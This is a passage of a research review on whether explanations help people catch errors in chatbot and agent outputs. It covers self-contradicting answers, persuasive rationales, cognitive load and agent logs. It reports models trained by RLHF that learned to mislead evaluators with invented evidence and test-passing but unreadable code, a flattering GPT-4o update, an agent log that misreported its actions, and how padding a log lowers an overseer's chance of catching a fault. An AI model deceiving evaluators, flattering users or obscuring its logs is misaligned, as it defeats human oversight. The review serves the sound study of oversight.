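The Moses illusion is a similar failure, except that the text conflicts with something the reader already knew. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. The usual explanation is that Moses is similar enough to Noah for the question to sound right. An overseer could likewise accept a wrong name in a chatbot's answer despite knowing the right one.

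### Chatbot answers that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues began with a smaller study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. Participants who noticed a contradiction tended to investigate it. One saw that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked about individual facts over three more rounds, and reached the right answer.

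Asking more questions did not help much in general. Participants repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. In 47 repeated tasks, only three answers changed, all from wrong to right, while confidence rose in 19.

In the main experiment, each of the 308 participants saw eight answers from the fictitious chatbot, four of them wrong. Participants received no feedback and agreed not to search the internet. The researchers had expected contradictions to matter, but did not add any on purpose. They compared every pair of statements within each of the 24 explanations to identify the three that contradicted themselves.

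The wrong explanation about Brazil never gives the country's share of South America's population, so readers had to calculate it themselves. Brazil's 213 million people are 49.5% of the continent's 430 million, which is less than two thirds, so the answer should have been "no". The chatbot called 213 million "a significant majority" and repeated its conclusion in the last sentence. In the explanation for the right answer, it did the division, wrote "roughly 48%" (using 440 million for the continent) and compared that with two thirds.

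Another explanation contained a contradiction that readers could spot without arithmetic. The chatbot claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then put skin at 64% and lungs at 83%. It added that the lungs' figure was "relative to their tissue composition", which readers could use to explain away the conflict. The third explanation began by stating that all mammals except the platypus bear live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs. Its final claim, that all mammals except monotremes (the group that contains both animals) bear live young, was true but answered a different question.

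Nine of the 12 wrong answers had no such contradiction, so even a reader who noticed every contradiction would have caught only three this way. For example, the chatbot supported the false claim that gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans with figures that look invented but fit the claim, 3,000 to 4,000 for gorillas and 1,000 to 2,000 for humans. It also wrongly claimed that more people have visited the Moon than the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and gave 12 moonwalkers and "fewer than 20" visitors to the trench. Those figures do not support the claim, but they do not contradict it either, because "fewer than 20" could mean 11 or fewer.

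### Is a self-contradicting explanation better than none?

People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). They also rated the contradictory explanations as slightly worse justifications, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59. Nineteen people wrote that they had disagreed with the chatbot because it contradicted itself, and one worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%.

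Still, 69.7% agreed with a wrong answer whose explanation contradicted it. The researchers expected most people to be able to notice these contradictions, since the explanations were under 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge. Some of those who agreed may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the chatbot anyway. Others may have rejected the answer without noticing it, since people also rejected wrong answers that came with no explanation.

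To find out whether an explanation helps, we need to compare answers that have one with answers that don't. Kim and colleagues claim in their introduction that people relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers without explanations, but the tests they describe in their results compare contradictory explanations with consistent ones.

| What came with the wrong answer | Cases | Detection rate |
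|---|---|---|
| No explanation and no sources | 308 | 21.8% |
| Sources but no explanation | 308 | 31.8% |
| Consistent explanation, with or without sources | 461 | 16.7% |
| Self-contradicting explanation, with or without sources | 155 | 30.3% |

The rows with explanations combine answers with and without sources, so the baseline should too. Pooling the two rows without explanations gives a detection rate of 26.8%. Detection was 3.5 percentage points higher with a self-contradicting explanation than with no explanation, with a margin of error of about eight points. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that these contradictions made people better at catching errors than a bare answer did. It shows more clearly that consistent explanations made people worse at catching errors.

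Across all explanations for wrong answers, people detected the error about 20% of the time, compared with 26.8% without explanations. If the rates in the table held generally, about three quarters of the explanations for wrong answers would have to contradict themselves before explanations stopped lowering detection, compared with a quarter in this sample. ChatGPT produced these explanations in the summer of 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer chances to catch errors by noticing contradictions.

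Even the gap between contradictory and consistent explanations may be partly due to the questions. The researchers did not randomly assign contradictions, and all 155 cases come from three questions, about Brazil, body water and mammals. People might have doubted the wrong answers to these questions whatever the explanation. A better experiment would randomly assign readers to a consistent or a contradictory explanation of the same wrong answer. It would also include contradictory explanations of right answers to measure false alarms, which this experiment could not measure.

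Sources let people check an explanation against something outside it. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer that conflicted with its sources. When answers had sources, people who clicked at least one link detected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. They also accepted more of the right answers, 81.7% compared with 74.8%. The d' was about 0.6 for people who clicked and about zero for those who did not. However, people chose whether to click, and the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Those who clicked also took about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

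Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of their benefit for wrong answers, lowering detection from 31.8% to 23.1%. It also raised acceptance of right answers from 73.4% to 79.9%, and d' barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.10. People clicked slightly less often with an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike some links chatbots provide.

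### A sound argument with the wrong conclusion

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to critical-thinking questions. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers put an error in the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged.

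In one question, participants had to judge GPT-5's answer on whether a statement assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. The statement was that freedom of speech is important in modern society and that a country that dictates opinion by law is not a democracy. GPT-5's reasoning was that the statement is about the present, not history, so the assumption is unnecessary, and its conclusion was "No". A planted error would keep the same reasoning but change the conclusion to "Yes".

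This is close to an ideal case for redundancy because the mistake comes after the reasoning, so a reader can find it by comparing the analysis with the last line. Yet participants probably caught about half the errors at most. The table gives the rates that the researchers estimated with a statistical model, with 95% intervals, and the d' values calculated from those rates.

| Length of answer | Detection rate | Right answers accepted | d' |
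|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) | 0.3 |

Some participants noticed the mismatch that the researchers had introduced between the steps and the conclusion. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". From an early look at the comments, the researchers thought people often trusted the steps but deferred to the conclusion. They suggested separating the two on the page to make a mismatch easier to see, but did not test this.

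They also concluded that medium-length answers might be a "sweet spot", giving readers enough reasoning to check without overwhelming them. They had predicted this beforehand, partly because an earlier study of note-taking had found that people learned most with a moderate amount of AI help. Having predicted the result makes their conclusion more credible, but the evidence for it is thin.

The intervals are wide enough that the medium-length rate could plausibly be as low as 36% and the long-answer rate as high as 49%. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference between medium and short answers just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between medium and long answers just misses it. This calculation may overstate the evidence, because the researchers' model accounted for some questions being harder than others but not for some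 people being better judges than others, even though each person made 15 judgements.

The small number of answers is a bigger problem than the small number of people. Seven wrong answers divided among three lengths is an average of just over two per length. One obvious error among the medium-length answers could produce most of their apparent advantage, and recruiting more participants would not fix that.

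The researchers also did not set the lengths of the answers. GPT-5 wrote answers of 42 to 150 words, and the researchers then sorted them into thirds by length. Each question had an answer of only one length, so even adjusting for question difficulty cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the question. The 15 questions covered five skills, including deduction and judging arguments, and some may have produced both longer answers and more obvious errors. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to write the same answer at several lengths and assign the versions to readers at random.

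Glenberg and colleagues came closer to such a test, because they kept the contradictory paragraph the same and added text before it. Their result supports the idea that extra text can hide a contradiction, but not that contradictions are also harder to find in very short texts, since their students found 79% of the contradictions in single paragraphs. However, the students had been told to look for contradictions. Friedman and colleagues asked participants whether an answer was correct, which is closer to what an overseer normally has to decide.

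### Would it help to point contradictions out?

Kim and colleagues suggested using software to find contradictions in a chatbot's answer and highlight them. They did not test the idea, so their experiment cannot show whether highlights would raise detection, false alarms or both.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a related design, an interface that breaks a chatbot's answer to a scholarly question into claims and shows the evidence for each. Participants reported less trust in the language model than they did with an ordinary interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on it did not change to a statistically significant degree. The researchers suggest that learning the new interface may have taken attention away from the writing task. They also suggest that the interface's openness may have made the whole system seem more trustworthy, even as people became more sceptical of the model. The experiment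 measured trust and reliance, so it does not show whether people would catch more errors if the interface marked contradictions.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a quarter of the wrong ones contradict themselves, as in Kim and colleagues' sample. A highlighter that found every contradiction would mark 50 wrong answers. If it also mistakenly marked 5% of the 800 right answers, or 40, then 44% of the marked answers would be right. An overseer who assumed that the 910 unmarked answers were sound would accept 150 wrong ones, an error rate of 16%, which is only a little better than the original 20%.

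Even an accurate mark helps only if someone acts on it. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that people shown several answers at once did not always treat disagreement between the answers as a bad sign. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people in the German-speaking world, participants often verified outputs that mattered to them personally or professionally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking.

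The experiments by Singer and colleagues suggest another approach, asking the reader a specific question. Their participants missed almost half of the inconsistencies when judging whether sentences fitted the text, but did much better when the same content was put to them as explicit questions. An interface could show "Is 213 million more than two thirds of 430 million?" beside the chatbot's answer about Brazil. Software would have to pick out the two relevant figures, and an experiment would have to include both right and wrong answers to show whether such questions help people tell them apart or only make people suspicious.

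## Does extra explanation make wrong answers more convincing?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Psychologists have identified several ways text can make a claim more convincing without adding evidence, and recent experiments have measured how much language models' explanations do this.

### Belief without new evidence

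Repetition alone can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and the students' ratings of those rose, whether the statements were true or false, while their ratings of new statements did not. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots.

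A chatbot also repeats a claim when it states its conclusion at the start and again at the end. But in these experiments, many other statements or several weeks came between the repetitions, so a claim could feel familiar without the reader remembering why. A reader who sees both copies on one screen knows why the claim feels familiar, so the effect may be weaker.

People also count the same evidence more than once when several reports share a single origin, an error economists call correlation neglect. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had people read news articles that agreed on a claim, such as a prediction about Japan's economy. The articles cited either different primary sources or the same one. Readers were equally confident in both cases, even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of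 Consensus* (Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, 2022) traced the illusion to doubt about whether the primary sources were independent. When the researchers made the independence obvious, people gave more weight to a consensus based on several sources than to one based on a single source.

Readers can seldom tell from a chatbot's answer that two derivations share an error. A reader who counts the two derivations as independent evidence makes the mistake that Yousif, Aboody and Keil observed.

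Irrelevant detail makes a poor explanation look better. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people overestimate how many others know what they know. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The researchers added a remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe that explained nothing to some of the explanations. Non-experts rated the circular explanations higher when they included this remark, but neuroscience experts did not.

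In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that people were more satisfied with longer explanations and with explanations that mentioned the brain, and that the two factors contributed separately. However, the experiments measured satisfaction with explanations of genuine findings, and participants didn't have to decide whether a claim was true, as someone checking an AI's answers does.

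### Longer answers, same judgement

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Others judged answers from a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

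The researchers varied length by asking for some explanations with no word limit and others in as few words as possible. Median lengths were 64 to 115 words for the first kind, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for the second. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each length came in three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure and sure), making nine versions. Across participants, every question appeared about equally often in each version, so the longer explanations were not concentrated on easier questions. Friedman and colleagues' comparison of answer lengths did not have this control.

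People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short explanations versus none.

The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If confidence follows the usual bell curves, AUC converts to sensitivity by d' = √2 × z(AUC).

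| Who judged, and from what | AUC | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|
| People, answer and stated confidence only | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| People, long explanation | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| People, the model's default explanation | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| The model, its own probabilities | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The first two rows come from the experiment on length, where the Bayes factor of 0.23 favoured no difference in sensitivity between them by about four to one. Roughly 100 words of reasons therefore raised confidence without changing sensitivity. The persuasive explanation in the invented example had the same effect, leaving d' unchanged and lowering the line for acceptance. The default explanations came from a separate experiment, and people may have done better there partly because those explanations did not state a level of confidence chosen regardless of whether the answer was right.

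In one example, a moving cart hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and the question is what the two then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but its short, confident explanation gave the reason that velocity "is conserved in collisions". This is false, since collisions conserve momentum. A physicist would notice the error and might wrongly reject the answer, but most participants didn't know enough physics to check the explanation.

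This result is limited because the questions were hard for people without training, and the researchers told those judging trivia not to look anything up. Longer explanations might help an expert who can test each step, although people who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not significantly better than the rest at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.600 against 0.579 for GPT-3.5's answers). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read the text superficially and used its length as a cue.

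### Nine useful words

The bottom row of that table shows that the models had information about their own errors that was missing from their explanations. Steyvers and colleagues tried to convey it through the wording. They kept only people's judgements of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, with "not sure" below a lower threshold, "somewhat sure" between the two thresholds and "sure" above the upper one. In that subset, people's estimates came closer to the models' true accuracy, and people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than those who read default explanations.

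The statement "I am not sure" helped people catch wrong answers when a paragraph of reasons did not, because the researchers had tied the statement to something that varied with whether the answer was correct.

However, this improvement was simulated. Each participant saw a mix of matched and mismatched wording, and the researchers discarded the mismatches afterwards. People who used a chatbot whose hedges were always reliable might learn to rely on them more, or might stop noticing them.

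Matching the wording helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and across these experiments they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. An overseer who suspects an error but cannot find the right answer needs someone to refer the question to.

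### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. For the reviews, the explanations included highlighted words, and for the test questions they were short arguments that people had written. People with AI help did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations did not add to the gain and made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether or not it was correct.

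Language models can now write such arguments for any prediction, and Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether that changes the result in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They showed 320 people a table of facts about a student or an adult, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass a course or the adult earned more than a certain income. The predictions were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation. The others read one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style, all of similar length. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

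The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy and increase reliance. Accuracy did not change significantly. Reliance rose, but most clearly with neutral explanations (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and the effect was weaker still with extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Readers seem to discount obvious attempts to persuade them, but not to be wary of calm explanations.

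If people follow a fairly accurate system more often without becoming more accurate, the extra agreement must include a disproportionate share of the system's errors. For example, if 70 of 100 predictions are right, explanations might raise the rate at which people follow right predictions by 3 percentage points and wrong ones by 7. People would then make 2.1 more correct decisions on the right predictions and 2.1 more mistakes on the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy would stay the same. Marusich and colleagues saw something like this: reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. They had not planned that analysis, so it needs repeating. An equal rise in both rates would have improved accuracy slightly, perhaps by too little for the experiment to detect.

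Explanations can also make people reject advice more often without improving their judgment. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant details. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

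The pattern has exceptions. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compared suggestions that came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In one of its two experiments, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it further. This result may differ from Steyvers and colleagues' because people could check the reason for a correction against the sentence and the grammar they already knew, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants often had nothing to check the reasons against.

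### Screening ideas for a health challenge

A field experiment lets us compare claims that people could check with claims they couldn't. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that runs competitions for social projects. They had 72 experts and 156 community screeners judge 48 real entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners used a list of criteria to decide whether each entry met the minimum standard for the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning facts could settle them, and others called for an opinion.

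The experiment had three conditions. In the first, screeners worked alone. In the second, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named any criterion the entry failed. In the third, GPT-4 also gave a written rationale, which the researchers regard as plausible but not necessarily faithful to how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions.

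Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners who had no help. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on an objective criterion. But when it recommended a fail on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they read a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as the others.

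Mouse activity data are consistent with this. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given a rationale. A sceptical reader can check a factual claim against the application more easily than a fluent opinion. But the link between clicking and overruling is only a correlation, and screeners who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to justify overruling it.

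Whether the rationales did harm depends on which entries deserved to pass. The researchers' conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that people screened better with either form of AI help than alone. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not improve quality further. A 2026 version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that bare recommendations improved decisions while narrative explanations did not. The narratives also led to substantially more false rejections, in which screeners turned down entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

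The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than unaided ones, but in each, adding a rationale to a recommendation brought no improvement. That comparison isolates the effect of the extra text. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Okoone, adds that the panel had four experts and that rationales also reduced how many weak entries screeners let through. Neither Wright nor Okoone reports how much false rejections rose, so readers cannot weigh the two effects against each other.

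The benchmark is also only four experts' opinion of early ideas, which can't establish whether those ideas would have worked. It is least reliable on the subjective criteria, where the rationales had their effect. The experiment covers one competition and one model, and nobody followed up on the rejected projects.

### How training can reward persuasion

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers have people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A rater who cannot verify an answer in the time available has to judge it by how it reads. Training then rewards any feature that makes a wrong answer look right as much as it rewards being right.

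Steyvers and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why models' explanations sound more confident than the models' own probabilities warrant. Their alternative is that a model writes text one piece at a time, so once it has given an answer, it continues with whatever text best fits that answer. If so, a model would write one-sided justifications even without preference training. They did not test either explanation.

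Comparing a model before and after such training helps separate the two. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues did this with questions about long passages and with programming problems, giving human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each output. After training, the models convinced evaluators more often but were not correct more often. Evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

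Those were small models, and companies have changed their methods since. For mathematics and programming, many now also check the final result automatically, so a wrong answer isn't rewarded for being persuasive. These checks don't usually assess the explanation written for the user. User approval still matters in commercial products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That case involved flattery rather than explanations of wrong answers, but the pressure also came from training on people's approval.

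It is less clear whether the newest models' explanations are more misleading. Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to models released after GPT-4o and compared the resulting text and predictions. They found no reason to expect human readers to respond in a substantially different way, but they did not repeat the experiment with people.

### When extra confidence is warranted

A defender of explanations can reply that most answers from a good system are right, so people who become more willing to accept them will usually be correct. This reply applies to Steyvers and colleagues' finding of overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. They deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models were right only about half the time. Confidence that was excessive there might be reasonable on everyday questions.

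The invented overseer from the start shows how far the reply goes. With the persuasive explanation, she accepts 85% of right answers instead of 70%, and 60% of wrong answers instead of 40%. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, each answer brings her on average 0.15 × (1 − e) fewer needless rejections and 0.20 × e more missed errors. The explanation is worthwhile if

cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a needless rejection < 0.75 × (1 − e) ÷ e

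| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Needless rejections avoided | Extra errors missed | A missed error may cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 147 | 4 | 37 times a needless rejection |
| 100 | 135 | 20 | 6.75 times |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 3 times |
| 500 | 75 | 100 | 0.75 times |

A traveller who doubts a correct train time might lose a minute checking the timetable, while one who trusts a wrong time might wait an hour for the next train. Missing an error is then 60 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, and the persuasive explanation leaves her worse off if more than about 1.2% of the answers are wrong. For film recommendations, where choosing a bad film is only slightly worse than passing over a good one, the same explanation would help her even if a third of the suggestions were poor.

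The answers she accepts also become less reliable. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the share of errors among those she accepts rises from 6.0% to 7.3%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls this share false trust and found it especially high when an explanation gave reasons only for the answer.

Even when the persuasive explanation helps her, it does so only by making her less suspicious, and she could get that benefit without reading it. If she knew how often the system was wrong, she could decide how much to doubt it given the stakes. For example, if she knew that the chatbot was right about 98% of train times but only 70% of visa rules, she would have a reason to worry less about train times and check the visa rules. A fluent paragraph under every answer instead encourages her to accept both.

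## When does extra text overload the person checking?

Extra text can make an overseer miss an error even when it doesn't persuade her of anything. She may never reach the passage that contains the clue, or she may forget the first of two conflicting figures before she reads the second. In a study by Glenberg and colleagues, students who were looking for contradictions found fewer of them in a paragraph when two others came before it. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can leave an overseer dozens of actions to review.

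### When leaving text out helps learners

Working memory holds information while people use it. Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, reviewed evidence that adults can hold about four items there when they can't rehearse or group them. A familiar group counts as one item, so a traveller can remember 14:40 as one time instead of four digits. To compare two figures in a log, she needs to keep both in mind at once. If a dozen other facts separate them, she will probably have to go back for the first, and will do so only if she realises it matters.

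Cognitive load theory, which Sweller and others developed from the 1980s, applies this limit to teaching. In *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991), Chandler and Sweller used a diagram of how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body. Some students saw only the diagram. Others also got sentences describing the flow it already showed, either printed on the diagram or separately. Students with the diagram alone learned the most, and those with the sentences printed on it learned the least. One explanation is that people can ignore separate text but can hardly avoid reading text on the picture they are studying.

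Psychologists call this the redundancy effect. Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Factors Moderating the Redundancy Effect in Multimedia Learning*, writes that it applies when people could understand each source on its own, and that teachers should then leave out the redundant one. The advice changes when the sources depend on each other. Leahy, Chandler and Sweller (2003), in *When Auditory Presentations Should and Should not be a Component*, found that when neither part made sense alone, people learned more from visual material with a spoken part than from an equivalent visual-only version.

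Whether a sentence is redundant also depends on the reader. For *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998), Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainees in the electrical trades to read wiring diagrams. Beginners needed written explanations in the diagrams, but these helped less as the trainees gained experience, and eventually the diagram alone worked better. Researchers now call this the expertise reversal effect. When an expert reads an explanation of something she already knows, matching it to her own understanding takes attention.

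Repeating words in another medium can help, however. *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Adesope and Nesbit, 2012) combined 57 studies of spoken and written lessons. Students learned more from speech with on-screen text than from speech alone, but no more than from text alone. The advantage over speech appeared among students who knew little about the subject, in lessons without pictures, and in lessons that ran at a fixed pace. Showing only key terms on the screen worked better than showing every word. People reading a chatbot's answer already have text and set their own pace, so these results give little reason to expect repetition to help them.

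### Why checking differs from learning

The lessons in these experiments were correct, so a second description of the blood flow never conflicted with the diagram and took up learners' attention without helping them. An overseer reads text that may be wrong, so a second description is useful to her because it might conflict with the first. Kalyuga's condition for leaving a source out is that people can understand it separately, which is also what makes it possible to check one source against another.

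Unlike a student, who has to take in the whole lesson and remember it for a test, an overseer can stop as soon as she finds one serious fault and forget everything afterwards. She may also be able to skip a paragraph that a student would have to study. Expertise also matters differently, because the developer who least needs an explanation of some code is also the most likely to notice that the explanation is wrong.

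The learning experiments therefore show that redundant text has a drawback, but they can't show whether the chance of exposing an error outweighs that drawback. Testing this requires experiments in which the material is sometimes wrong.

### More detail for clinicians

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images alone, then ten with each of four versions of an AI system that was 81% accurate. Each version added something to the one before. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), what appear to be the same 28 clinicians rated how demanding and stressful each version was on five-point scales. The table gives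 estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| What the system showed | Clinicians' accuracy | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| Plus a probability for each diagnosis | 74.1% | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Plus the suspected location of the tumour | 66.3% | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| Plus high- and low-confidence areas | 66.8% | 1.61 | 1.29 |

Clinicians did better with each of the four versions than alone, but their accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when the system began marking locations. They also spent about 55% longer per image with the fullest version than with the bare diagnosis, and found it harder to understand.

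This looks like overload, but self-rated mental demand did not rise significantly with any version. According to the 2025 paper's discussion, the fullest version increased it, but the paper's own estimate for that version is slightly lower than for the bare diagnosis. Stress rose significantly only when the system first showed locations. People can misjudge their own mental effort, so overload remains possible, but these ratings do not support it.

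The 2025 paper also suggests that high confidence scores made clinicians too trusting. It reports that accuracy fell 1.5 points for high-confidence predictions, which was significant (p = 0.02), and 8.7 points for low-confidence predictions, which was not (p = 0.675). Both results could be correct only if the 8.7-point estimate were far less precise, which the paper's other results make unlikely. The paper may have swapped the two p-values, which would remove the evidence for overreliance.

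A bigger weakness is that every clinician saw the versions in the same order, from least to most detail, so tiredness or harder images late in the session could also explain the drop. A better study would vary the order, give different clinicians different versions of the same image, and report detection and false alarm rates as well as accuracy.

### Reading a quarter of the log

Extra text can also overload an overseer because she lacks the time to read it all. Suppose she can read only a random quarter of an agent's log and notices half the faults she reads. She then has a 12.5% chance (25% × 50%) of catching a fault that is visible in only one place.

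Suppose an agent pads its log to twice the length with harmless text. The person checking it has no more time than before, so she reads only an eighth of the log instead of a quarter. If the same fault is visible in four separate places, she misses it only if she misses it in all four. The chance of that is 0.875⁴, or about 59%, so she catches the fault about 41% of the time.

| | Visible in one place | Visible in four separate places |
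|---|---|---|
| Original log | 12.5% | 41% |
| Log padded to twice the length | 6.3% | 23% |

Padding roughly halves her chances in both columns, and spreading the evidence more than triples them in both rows. The three extra places also lengthen the log, but in this example they would remain worthwhile until it reached about 3.8 times its original length.

The 41% figure holds only if each place gives her an independent chance to notice the fault. If all four are in the same passage, she reads all of them or none, and her chance drops to about 23%. Noticing may also depend on what she knows. If she would recognise half of all faults wherever they appeared and never recognise the other half, four separate places give her a 34% chance. If both problems apply, her chance is 12.5%, the same as without the repetition.

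When an agent copies a misread date into four passages, the repetition helps the person checking only if each passage also contains something that conflicts with the date, such as a day of the week or a screenshot of the calendar.

The example also leaves out false alarms. She is also more likely to notice a harmless oddity if it appears in four places, and by the same amount, so spreading evidence improves her judgement only if real faults leave more visible traces than harmless oddities do. Real overseers also don't read at random. Many look at the final answer first and read further only if something there seems wrong.

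### What people missed in an agent's log

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent strains working memory because a person has to keep track of its goals, plan, current state and past actions. Agents also produce this material faster than anyone can review it properly. The paper does not test this position, but a group mostly at Microsoft Research has observed people trying to oversee agents.

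*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Its log lists the plan, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots, which means much of it repeats the same events in different forms.

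In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent whenever they liked. The results below exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrongly |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes for a family | 10 of 12 |

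The one failure with the pizza happened because the participant trusted the log. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log recorded that the agent had added three items, but the browser showed only two in the basket. Checking the basket would have exposed the error, whereas more log entries about the same action could have repeated it.

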